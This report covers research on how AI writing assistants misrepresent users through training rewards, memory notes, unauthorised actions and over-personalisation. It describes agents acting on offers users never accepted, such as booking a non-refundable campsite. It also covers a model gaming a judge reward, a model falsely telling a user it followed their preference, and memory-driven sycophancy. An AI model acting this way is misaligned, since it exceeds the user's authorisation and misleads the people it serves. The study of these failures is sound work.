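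The researchers tested 39 models on 3,344 pairs and told them to use only the passage. Of these models, 35 answered without enough evidence clearly more often than they abstained when the evidence was there. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the questions that lacked evidence, and 56.6% when it reasoned at length first. All the models sometimes gave the correct answer after it had been removed from the passage, which suggests they were drawing on memory. In most model families, larger models did this more often.

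The researchers then trained four smaller models with these rewards:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not enough evidence | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The mix of examples affects what a model learns from these rewards. Suppose a share s of the examples contain enough evidence. A model that always answered, and was right whenever the evidence allowed it, would earn s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average. If s is 75%, it would earn 0.5 without ever learning to abstain. If s is 50%, it would earn zero on average, as would a model that always abstained, so a model could do better only by telling the two kinds of passage apart. Consistent with this, models trained only on passages with enough evidence almost stopped abstaining in the experiments, those trained only on passages without it stopped answering, and results were best near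 an even mix.

Training on both versions of each question produced large gains. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model answered one version correctly and correctly abstained on the other, for questions that required combining several passages.

| Model | Before training | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9% | 60.5% |
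| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 61.0% |

The pairing of examples mattered as well as their balance. In another experiment, all the answerable training examples came from one dataset and all the unanswerable ones from another. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained on 61.7% of answerable questions of the type it had only seen without evidence. It seems to have learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence. For a writing assistant, this is a reason not to take all the examples of missing facts from, say, complaint letters. It would be better to include the same job application with and without a fact about payroll.

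The reward values would also need to change. When the evidence is sufficient, the scheme scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention. In a letter, a false statement about the applicant is usually worse than a blank. An assistant also has alternatives to abstaining, such as asking the user.

### Using a judge's opinion as the reward

A letter has no single correct version, so the reward for writing one would probably have to come from a judge model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested a reward based on how likely a judge was to say "yes" to a general question, such as whether the supplied text supports an answer, regardless of whether the answer seems true.

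They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading questions and tested it on FaithEval, a benchmark of how models handle passages that are incomplete, inconsistent or contrary to fact. They used only the passages that contradict common knowledge. The model scored 28.2% before this training. Rewarding correct answers raised the score to 61.8%, and adding the judge's reward raised it to 70.4%. However, adding the judge's reward also lowered average accuracy on the ordinary reading questions from 62.1% to 57.0%.

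A judge's reward becomes less reliable as the model learns to exploit it. In a long training run on mathematics problems, the judge's ratings kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had started to fill its solutions with claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Using four judge models didn't prevent this, but showing the judge the correct answer in 1% of cases largely did. A developer training a model to write letters could probably do the same with a small set of letters whose claims people have checked.

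### From encyclopaedic passages to personal facts

None of these training studies tested models on information users supplied about themselves. PFaithBench and GRACE draw mainly on Wikipedia, with some exam passages in GRACE, and the other studies use similar reading questions. Most of the models they trained had 0.6B to 8B parameters, probably far fewer than the largest assistants have. Nie and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the method works for dialogue or long-form writing.

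Personal facts might be easier for a model to follow, because it has no memorised answer about the applicant. But it still has expectations about applicants in general, and training doesn't fully remove the influence of prior knowledge. After training on pairs, Llama 3.1 8B handled 76.0% of PFaithBench pairs correctly when the passages agreed with the real world, but only 42.4% when they contradicted it.

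Rewards designed for general knowledge may also be wrong for personal writing. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, argue that rewarding faithfulness alone makes models rely too heavily on documents. In their example, a document gives 1949 as the publication date of George Orwell's *1984*, and a model answers that he wrote it in 1949. He had written it in 1948. They propose judging each sentence for faithfulness and then for correctness, with a reward of

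correctness + 0.5 × faithfulness.

The example is arguably a failure of faithfulness anyway, since a publication date doesn't show when someone wrote a book. Turning "helped prepare" into "led" is the same kind of error. Ma and colleagues have a good reason to check correctness for encyclopaedic questions, because documents can be wrong and a model's own answer may be more accurate. But a judge model has no way to check whether the applicant led the audit, so a correctness reward could favour whatever sounds typical of a bookkeeper.

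## Storing what the user said and agreed to

Training can teach a model to keep to the text it receives, but in a later conversation that text may be a stored note instead of the user's own words. If the note contains "certified accountant", a perfectly faithful model will repeat it, even if the user never said "certified". An assistant with memory therefore has to be as careful with its notes as with what it writes for the user.

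### From a remark to an action

A system can change a user's remark when it writes a note about the remark, updates the note, retrieves it for a new request, or uses it in a later text.

Shortening what someone said into a note can reverse its meaning. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike of the birds. The system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another example, the assistant calls the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user calls them Linda and Joseph, and the system stores "Mark".

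Systems have to update notes because facts change, but an automatic update can add something the user never said. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember", and its notes went stale. In the June 2026 version, a background process draws on many conversations and revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The new note is usually right, but the user may have cancelled the trip. A similar revision could turn "has an accounting exam in June" into "took an accounting exam in June", which is a step closer to recording the user as certified.

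An update can also destroy the evidence for a note. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and that Memobase deletes sources. Without the source, nobody can check whether "certified" was the applicant's word or the assistant's. Supermemory keeps the passage each memory came from.

Retrieval usually searches for notes that resemble the new request, but a user's agreement is often too short for such a search to find. Chen and colleagues describe an assistant that offered to handle returns without checking first. The memory system, A-Mem, stored both the offer and the user's reply but retrieved neither when the user later wanted to return four scarves.

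Finally, the model may fail to apply a condition in its input. One user in the same study agreed to video "for calls with Leah only". Three of the four models tested also set up video for a call with the user's editor, Priya, and one of them mentioned the restriction while doing so.

### HaluMem: checking each stage

Most memory tests score a system's answers to questions asked at the end. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the system never stored the fact, failed to update it, or had the right note and answered wrongly. HaluMem measures storing, updating and answering separately. It contains long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, whose jobs, health, friendships and tastes change over the years. For each session, the researchers listed the facts a system should store and the notes it should change. They compared these lists with the system's notes right after it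 processed the session, then asked questions that depended on those notes.

The conversations also include 2,648 distractors, which are false but plausible details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. A good system should leave them out. The table shows results for the standard version, in which each user's conversations run to about 160,000 tokens.

| System | Listed facts stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Distractors ignored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
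|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| Mem0 (graph version) | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% |

The accuracy of stored entries was below 62% in all five systems that the researchers could measure. (They couldn't measure Zep, which offers no way to list the entries from a single session.) Most of the inaccuracy came from extra entries, which matched none of the facts the systems were supposed to keep. Entries that matched one of those facts were 86% to 92% accurate, while the published totals imply that the rest averaged at most about 15%. MemOS wrote 71,793 entries from conversations in which the researchers had marked 14,948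 memories.

All the systems except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. They rarely made a wrong update, but Chen, Niu and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength. If a system never stored the user's old job, for example, it has nothing to change when the user is promoted, so the systems had few chances to make a wrong update.

The distractor scores should be read with similar care, because a system that stored nothing would ignore every distractor. In a longer version of the test, with about a million tokens per user and many irrelevant exchanges, Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the distractors but stored only 3.2% of the listed facts. MemOS stored 81.9% of the facts but ignored only 28.9% of the distractors. None of the systems was good at both. A writing assistant needs to do both, for example by remembering that the applicant works part-time while discarding an earlier draft's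 claim that they were certified.

Errors in the notes carried over into answers. The best system, MemOS, answered 67.2% of questions correctly in the standard version, and 15% to 30% of each system's answers were wrong or invented.

Some of the benchmark's authors work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which came first on stored facts, updates and answers. The benchmark rewards wide coverage, which suits a system that stores a lot, though the authors also report that MemOS was the worst at ignoring distractors. The scores also deserve some caution because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged the notes and the answers after writing the answers itself and helping to create the fictional users. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and found 95.7% of the reference items correct, which supports the lists of facts but not GPT-4o's verdicts.

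### Five replies to the same offer

A distractor in HaluMem is a false detail. An assistant's offer isn't true or false, and what matters is how the user answered it. Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 160 scenarios, half of them about preferences and the rest about delegated tasks and working conventions. In one scenario, a user mentions an invitation from a friend in their painting class. The assistant accepts it for them and offers to accept all future invitations whenever their calendar is free. The conversation then continues in one of five ways:

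- **Accepted:** the user tells the assistant to make that the default.
- **Unacknowledged:** the user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.
- **Limited:** the user agrees, but only for friends from the painting class.
- **Revised:** the user agrees, then in a later session tells the assistant to ask before replying.
- **Absent:** the assistant never makes the offer.

Months later, the user mentions that Kevin from work has invited them to birthday drinks and that they are free. The assistant should accept the invitation at once if the user had made accepting the default, and ask first if the user had only asked about grass stains.

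The 800 test cases are five versions each of 160 scenarios. The researchers spread them over the histories of ten fictional people, each with 18 sessions across two to five months. Within a scenario, the later request stays the same, and the history changes only where the offer and the user's response to it require. When an offer was meant to go unacknowledged, the user couldn't reply with "okay" or "thanks", or even begin a request with "also", because any of these might count as acceptance.

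An agent that asked before every action would never do anything unauthorised, but it would be useless to someone who had already agreed. The main score, called sensitivity, therefore uses pairs of cases:

sensitivity = average of s(accepted) × s(unacknowledged),

where s is 1 if the agent does the right thing and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always asks gets 0 for the accepted case, so the product is 0 for every pair. An agent that always acts gets 0 for the unacknowledged case and also scores nothing. An agent that acted at random with probability p, whatever the user had replied, would score p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than 0.25.

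| Model | No history | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

No memory system scored above 0.23 with any model, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. The user's reply evidently had little effect on what the agents did. Ordinary memory tests wouldn't have revealed this. With the same Qwen model, LangMem scored 0.75 on a test of changing preferences, and MemOS scored the same on a test of updated facts.

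The agents handled limits somewhat better. On a second paired score, an agent must act when a request falls within the user's limit and ask when it falls outside. The best result with a memory system was 0.38, and DeepSeek reached 0.43 with the full history.

All four models are small, fast versions, and larger ones might do better. Two human annotators who hadn't seen the official answers agreed with them on the right action in 88% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an agent may act first if it openly states its assumption.

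### Why a better memory can make things worse

Giving an agent more of the conversation doesn't necessarily help, because the extra material may include an assistant's offer without the user's response. When the researchers added the assistant's offers to Mem0's notes, Qwen acted on 53% of the offers the user hadn't acknowledged, up from 26%. When they also added whether the user had accepted each offer, the rate fell to 29%. In one case, an assistant had offered to book campsites automatically and the user hadn't responded. Three models asked before booking a site with a $95 non-refundable deposit when their notes left out the offer, but all three booked it when the notes included the offer.

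More reasoning didn't make up for the missing information either. The researchers ran DeepSeek with and without step-by-step reasoning and varied what it knew about the offers:

| Information available | Sensitivity without reasoning | Sensitivity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's offers only | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| The full conversation | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| The offers and whether the user accepted them | 0.43 | 0.73 |

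Reasoning helped greatly once the model had an explicit record of the user's answer, though it still mishandled about a quarter of the pairs. Without that record, the model has to find a short reply among 18 sessions of conversation and work out what it meant. A developer who wants an agent to respect agreements should therefore record acceptance explicitly before paying for a model that reasons longer.

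Systems lose the user's answer at different points. An auditing model tried to tell from each system's notes whether the user had accepted the assistant's suggestion. It succeeded for 94% of pairs when given everything A-Mem had stored, but for none when given only the notes A-Mem retrieved. With LangMem, it succeeded for only 14% even from the stored notes, so better retrieval wouldn't help much. In one case, LangMem stored a note that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", although the assistant had suggested them and the user had responded by asking when their passport expired. All four models relied on this note when buying the next audiobook, and Qwen told the user that it had followed their preference.

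### Offers that turn into facts

The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which manage their own notes. The agents' sensitivity was between 0.06 and 0.21. When an agent kept an unacknowledged offer in memory, it nearly always recorded the offer as something the user had confirmed or as a fact about the user.

| Agent and model | Unacknowledged offers kept | Kept offers recorded as confirmed or as facts |
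|---|---|---|
| Hermes with Qwen | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes with DeepSeek | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis with DeepSeek | 29% | 100% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all unacknowledged offers that ended up appearing to have the user's authority. This share ranges from about 19% for Hermes with DeepSeek to 63% for Hermes with Qwen. OpenJarvis also preserved the limits in only 4% to 11% of the limited agreements it kept, perhaps because it extracts facts one turn at a time and has no place to record a limit.

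Turning memory on made the agents more likely to act in general. With Qwen, Hermes asked for needless confirmation 24 percentage points less often, but it also acted on unacknowledged offers 14 points more often. A product team that measured only how often its agent bothered users would have missed the second change.

### A ledger of agreements

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new training and works alongside an existing memory system. They call it the Grounding Layer, and it has three parts:

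1. **A ledger.** After each session, a model updates a list of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, what it covers, its status and scope, any earlier version, and the dialogue that supports it. An assistant's proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it.
2. **A gate.** Before the agent sends, buys or changes anything, a model finds the relevant entry and fixed rules decide what happens. A confirmed arrangement lets the action through. A pending or rejected one means the agent must ask, and a limited one applies only within its limits.
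3. **A look back.** If the gate allows the action, the software retrieves six relevant exchanges from the original dialogue and checks them for a proposal or revision that the ledger missed.

The remedy raised sensitivity in all ten combinations of two models and five kinds of memory. With LangMem, DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 and Qwen's from 0.21 to 0.51. Unauthorised actions, meaning actions on an ignored offer or outside a limit, fell from 30% to 9% of relevant cases for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen.

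The drop in unauthorised actions is more impressive than the sensitivity scores, which never exceeded 0.56. Few unauthorised actions were left, so many of the remaining failures were probably unnecessary questions to users who had already agreed. For an agent that can spend money or send messages, asking an unnecessary question is better than acting without permission.

The ledger may not be responsible for all the improvement. A comparison using MemOS kept the authorisation rules and the look back at the dialogue but removed the ledger. DeepSeek did clearly better with the ledger (0.44) than without it (0.27). Qwen scored 0.41 with it and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who can't build a full ledger could therefore start with these checks.

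Two details of the design would need attention in a real product. If the gate itself breaks down, the action goes ahead, but stopping would be safer if the action is irreversible. The agent also receives the whole ledger with every request, which is practical after 18 sessions but might not be after several years.

### Acceptance without a "yes"

The benchmark's users either accept an offer clearly or change the subject. Real users are seldom so tidy.

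 In 1,796 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, the researchers found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. They sorted the users' responses to these proposals:

| Response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Implicit acceptance | 41.3% |
| No uptake | 24.3% |
| Revision | 21.5% |
| Explicit acceptance | 7.3% |
| Rejection | 3.5% |
| Acceptance with a limit | 2.0% |

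Implicit acceptance means the user moves the proposed activity forward without agreeing to it in words. If an assistant offers to register someone for in-person classes now and in future, and they reply "Email me the schedule and the address", they seem content with this registration but haven't said anything about future ones. Models did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but explicit agreement is clearly rare. A system that waited for it would treat most cooperative users as if they hadn't answered.

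Current systems handle implicit agreement inconsistently. The researchers took 40 scenarios in which the user accepted an offer and rewrote them so that the user agreed only implicitly. Of the offers it kept, LangMem recorded 79% as general preferences, almost the same as when the user had ignored the offer (77%). MemOS did so for 5%. When the later request came, DeepSeek acted without asking in 31% of cases after implicit acceptance, 31% after the user had ignored the offer, and 43% after explicit acceptance, averaged over four kinds of memory.

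A sensible rule is that implicit acceptance covers only the current task. Suppose the assistant offers to use a friendlier tone in all the applicant's letters, and the applicant replies, "Make the opening warmer too." The assistant can use the friendlier tone in this letter but should ask before using it in the next one.

### What a memory record should hold

Several research groups have reached similar conclusions about what to store. *MoM* (2026) proposes that memory should track what is currently true, where that information came from and its status. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) includes a prompt for building each note from a subject, a relation, a concrete value and any "needed qualifier". The qualifier would keep "basic" attached to "QuickBooks".

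For the bakery applicant, three records might look like this:

| Field | A stated fact | A limited agreement | An unanswered offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | User | Assistant | Assistant |
| Wording | "I know basic QuickBooks." | "I'll leave your current manager out of your letters." | "I'll use a friendlier tone from now on." |
| User's reply | None needed | "Yes, until I've handed in my notice." | "What does a bookkeeping test involve?" |
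| Status | Stated by the user | Accepted with a limit | Pending |
| Scope | The user's skills on this date | Letters written before the user resigns | None |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

The exact wording matters because a summary may lose a qualifier that a later reader can't restore. The date matters because "basic" may be out of date in a year. If the applicant later says they are proficient, the system should add a new record that supersedes the old one and keep the old one for reference. Recording the speaker separately from the status lets the assistant use its own idea once the user has agreed to it, without attributing it to the user.

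A statement in a record like this can still be false. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system that links each fact to its evidence, points out that provenance shows only what a source supports. If the applicant jokes that they practically own the bakery, the record can preserve the remark and who made it, but someone still has to recognise the joke. That is easier with the original words than with a note that reads "co-owns a bakery".

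### What users can see and correct

Users of the major assistants can inspect and change at least part of what the assistant remembers. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as they stood between August and October 2026. Some controls depend on the user's plan and region.

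| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A summary that may omit details; some users can switch to a list of saved memories | All memories, arranged by topic | A summary, also available by asking "What do you know about me?" |
| How they can correct it | Type a correction, edit a saved memory or tell ChatGPT | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude | Add, correct or delete details in the summary |
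| What deleting a chat does | May leave a saved memory from that chat in place | Leaves memories from that chat in place | Stops Gemini from using that chat for personalisation |

A summary is quicker to read than a long list, but users can't correct an error that the summary omits. ChatGPT partly makes up for this by sometimes showing sources under a reply, such as a past chat or saved memory. OpenAI cautions that these may not include everything that shaped the reply. Claude links to the original chats when it refers to earlier conversations.

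Users may have to delete a detail from several places before an assistant stops using it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a detail without deleting its source. To remove a saved memory fully, users have to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies in files or connected apps. When Gemini also draws on apps such as Gmail, Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could get the detail again from either source.

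The companies also differ on sensitive information. By default, Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, religion or politics, and Anthropic lists some details that Claude never saves, including immigration status and financial account numbers. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when its memory feature is on, but users can avoid this by opening a temporary chat.

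Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page describes a label showing who first suggested a detail or whether the user agreed to it. An applicant who finds "certified accountant" among their memories can correct it, but they would have to find and read the original chat to learn where it came from.

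## Deciding when stored information about a user applies

A stored note can record exactly what the user said and still lead an assistant to misrepresent them later. Suppose the bakery applicant wanted day shifts because they had accounting classes in the evening, and the assistant noted "wants day shifts." If the assistant repeats this in next year's letters, after the course has ended, the applicant may miss out on an evening job they would have taken.

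Google has described similar mistakes in Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. The assistant may also suggest an anniversary dinner to someone whose relationship has ended. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds the example of a parent the model takes for a golf lover because they appear in hundreds of golf-course photos, when they were there only because of their son.

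### Over-personalisation

Over-personalisation means using information about the user where the request doesn't call for it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides it into irrelevance, repetition (near-identical answers to different questions) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Its 1,700 test items come from the long conversation histories of 20 people. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

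That drop is large partly because a model without memory has no stored information to overuse. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 48.2 with Mem0. The analysis of causes is more useful. Memory systems returned notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the question itself. Better search wouldn't fully solve this, since a note can match a question's topic and still be irrelevant. For example, the applicant's job at a bakery is irrelevant to a question about the history of bread.

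Newer models have the same difficulty. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but only one calls for the preference. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version they can afford it, and in the other they have only enough credit for the self-serve urn. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

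Both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and models used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. These figures probably overstate the harm. Someone that particular about coffee might prefer to wait, and the researchers excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which can be a sensible way to handle doubt. But the models did better when choosing between ready-made replies, getting both right in up to 66.4% of pairs, so they can sometimes select a suitable answer that they wouldn't write.

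### Information that is out of date

Users rarely announce that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and months later mentions breaking a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should realise it. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest existing model tested, got 55.2% right overall.

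The table shows results for scenarios like the broken leg, where a change in one part of the user's life affects another. CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype.

| Question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | 69.0% | 89.0% |
| Assumes that it does | A request for a maintenance plan for a bike ridden daily | 14.0% | 75.0% |
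| Doesn't mention it | A request for this week's commute plan | 55.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini did better when the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. Even then, it scored 92.0% when asked directly but only 30.0% when the question assumed the old fact. An assistant may need to check the premises of a request as well as its notes.

CUPMEM does this checking when it stores a new remark. A model looks for older entries that the remark might affect, even indirectly, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as stale or unresolved. CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall using GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. CUPMEM did less well on ordinary requests, which suggests that labelling a fact as stale doesn't ensure that the model acts on the change.

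Some of the expected conclusions go too far for an assistant that writes in a user's name. In one example, a user who lived in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday. The assistant should ask before changing the address on a letter.

A text can also need outdated facts. The scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026), a paper on invalidating old memories, allow answers to use outdated information as evidence about the past and penalise them only for presenting it as current. Résumés are mostly about the past, so after the applicant leaves the bakery, the job still belongs in their résumé, but in the past tense.

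### Factual answers that follow the user's history

A user's history can also make an assistant get facts wrong. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a personalisation-induced hallucination, which occurs when the model's most likely answer to a question is correct without the user's history but wrong with it.

The PFQABench test has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half are questions that require the user's history, such as those about something the user mentioned earlier. The other half are factual questions that resemble the user's past conversations but can't be answered from them. Three models received the history in four ways and answered only 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the researchers supplied more history.

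The prompts may have caused some of these failures. All four told the model to base its answer on the past chats or a summary of them, even when these didn't contain the answer. A model that obeyed and reported finding nothing would have counted as wrong.

The researchers also simulated the effect on learners. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters played students, and larger models taught them 100 facts they hadn't known. Students whose teacher had a user's history scored 10.5% lower on average than those whose teacher had none. However, the teachers without a history were told to explain in detail, step by step, while those with one were told to answer concisely from it. This difference could account for much of the drop. The students were also language models, so the result is weak evidence about people.

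### Steering the model away from the history

The proposed remedy adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, and has three steps:

1. **Find the layer most affected.** A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers run questions with and without the history and measure how unlikely the right answer seems at each layer. They choose the layer where the history makes the largest and most consistent difference.
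2. **Estimate the risk.** A small classifier, called a probe, reads the activity at that layer. It gives a number *p* between 0 and 1 for how likely the history is to be distorting a factual answer.
3. **Remove or reduce the influence.** Hard steering subtracts the history's whole effect when *p* reaches a threshold. Soft steering adds γ(*p* − 0.5)*s* to the activity, where *s* points from typical personal answers towards typical factual ones and γ sets the strength. Mixed steering uses the hard method at or above the threshold and the soft one below it.

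With γ = 3, soft steering adds 1.2*s* when *p* = 0.9, which weakens the history's influence, and −0.6*s* when *p* = 0.3, which strengthens it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when the software retrieved relevant past chats.

| Method | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

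Mixed steering restored most of the factual accuracy with little harm to personal answers. In the simulation, it also raised the students' scores by 7.0% on average.

It is less clear that the probe detects distortion. Its training examples were factual questions whose answers the history had distorted and personal questions that needed the history, so it may have learned only to tell factual questions from personal ones. Many real questions are both. For example, the answer to "How long will my certificate take?" depends on the course's rules and on how many hours the applicant can study.

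The steered models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internal activity, which commercial services generally don't give developers. Developers using these services could try something simpler, such as leaving the user's history out of the prompt for purely factual questions.

### Settling the content before the style

Even a preference about style can change the content of an answer. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) call a model robust if it answers correctly, follows relevant preferences and ignores irrelevant ones. They tested fourteen models on multiple-choice questions with and without a stated preference. When given a relevant preference, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B missed about 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without one, and Mistral 7B missed 26%. A request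 for brevity, for example, could cut short the reasoning a question needed.

A preference can also make an answer incomplete without making it false. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) asked five models about 100 everyday decisions. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that lacked decision-critical information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include the critical information. When a user asked where to put a generator, Gemini included the warning about distance from the house in 23 words.

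Results were better in both studies when the model worked out the content before adapting it to the user. Okite and colleagues had the model answer without any preferences and then adapt that answer to the user. For Llama 3 70B, the share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5%. Cahyono had the model list one to three essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction not to omit anything important. An assistant writing a letter could similarly choose the facts before applying a stored preference for short letters.

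### Agreement with remembered opinions

Memory can also make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related multiple-choice question. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions for which a model chose the correct answer without the conversation history but the user's wrong answer with it.

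On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% when it had Mem0's notes. The rate rose much less on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The risk seems greatest where an answer depends on judgement.

The notes often preserved the user's opinion without the assistant's objection. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or argued back (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Replacing Mem0's notes with summaries of what both the user and the assistant said cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8% and didn't reduce accuracy on a separate test of recall. The researchers caution that their summaries had no way to handle updates and might work less well over long histories.

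Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 real users. Of the kinds of context they tested, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The opposite error

An assistant that ignored its memory would avoid all these problems, but users would have to repeat themselves, and it might suggest a steakhouse to someone who had said they don't eat meat. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models misused memories and how often they failed to use relevant ones. In the median model, facts from one part of a user's life inappropriately affected answers about another in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three answers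 was bad, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

They then tried passing on only the notes that closely resembled the request. As they tightened the filter, the average rate of inappropriate use fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. When another model selected the notes instead, inappropriate use fell only from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%.

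A model can be good both at using helpful memories and at avoiding inappropriate use of them. Claude Opus 4.5 used memories inappropriately in 18.0% of cases and failed to use helpful ones in 2.0%, compared with 13.0% and 53.0% for GPT-4o. Prompts that told models to judge the relevance of each memory, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts, balanced the two kinds of error better than prompts that told them to ignore memories by default.

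### A procedure for judging relevance

Before using a stored note, an assistant can ask four questions:

1. **Does the request call for it?** A shared topic isn't enough. The note should make the answer more accurate or more useful to this user.
2. **Is it current?** The assistant should check the date and look for later remarks that might have changed it. For a text about the past, an old fact may still be right.
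3. **Did the user say it about this context?** The recipient, the occasion, the user's role, and the time or money available may all differ.
4. **Would the user expect it here?** A detail shared in a chat about health may be true and useful, but the user may not want an employer to read it.

If the answer to any question is clearly no, the assistant should leave the note out. If it is unsure, it can weigh the harm a mistake would do against the trouble of asking, as with any missing fact. An allergy is worth checking even if the note is old, but a preference for a cheerful tone usually isn't. The questions are based on the failures these researchers found, but none of the researchers tested this exact procedure.

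For the bakery applicant, it might work like this:

| Stored note | New request | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Wants day shifts (said during evening classes) | A cover letter a year later | Asks whether this still applies |
| Works part-time at a bakery | A complaint to a landlord about a leak | Leaves it out |
| Thinks any bookkeeper can sign off an audit | A question about who may sign one | Answers from reliable sources and points out the difference |
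| Prefers short answers | A question about giving notice at work | Identifies what the applicant must know, then shortens the answer |
| Doesn't want their current manager to know about the job search | A list of referees for a new application | Leaves the manager off the list |

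## Checking a draft before it is sent in the user's name

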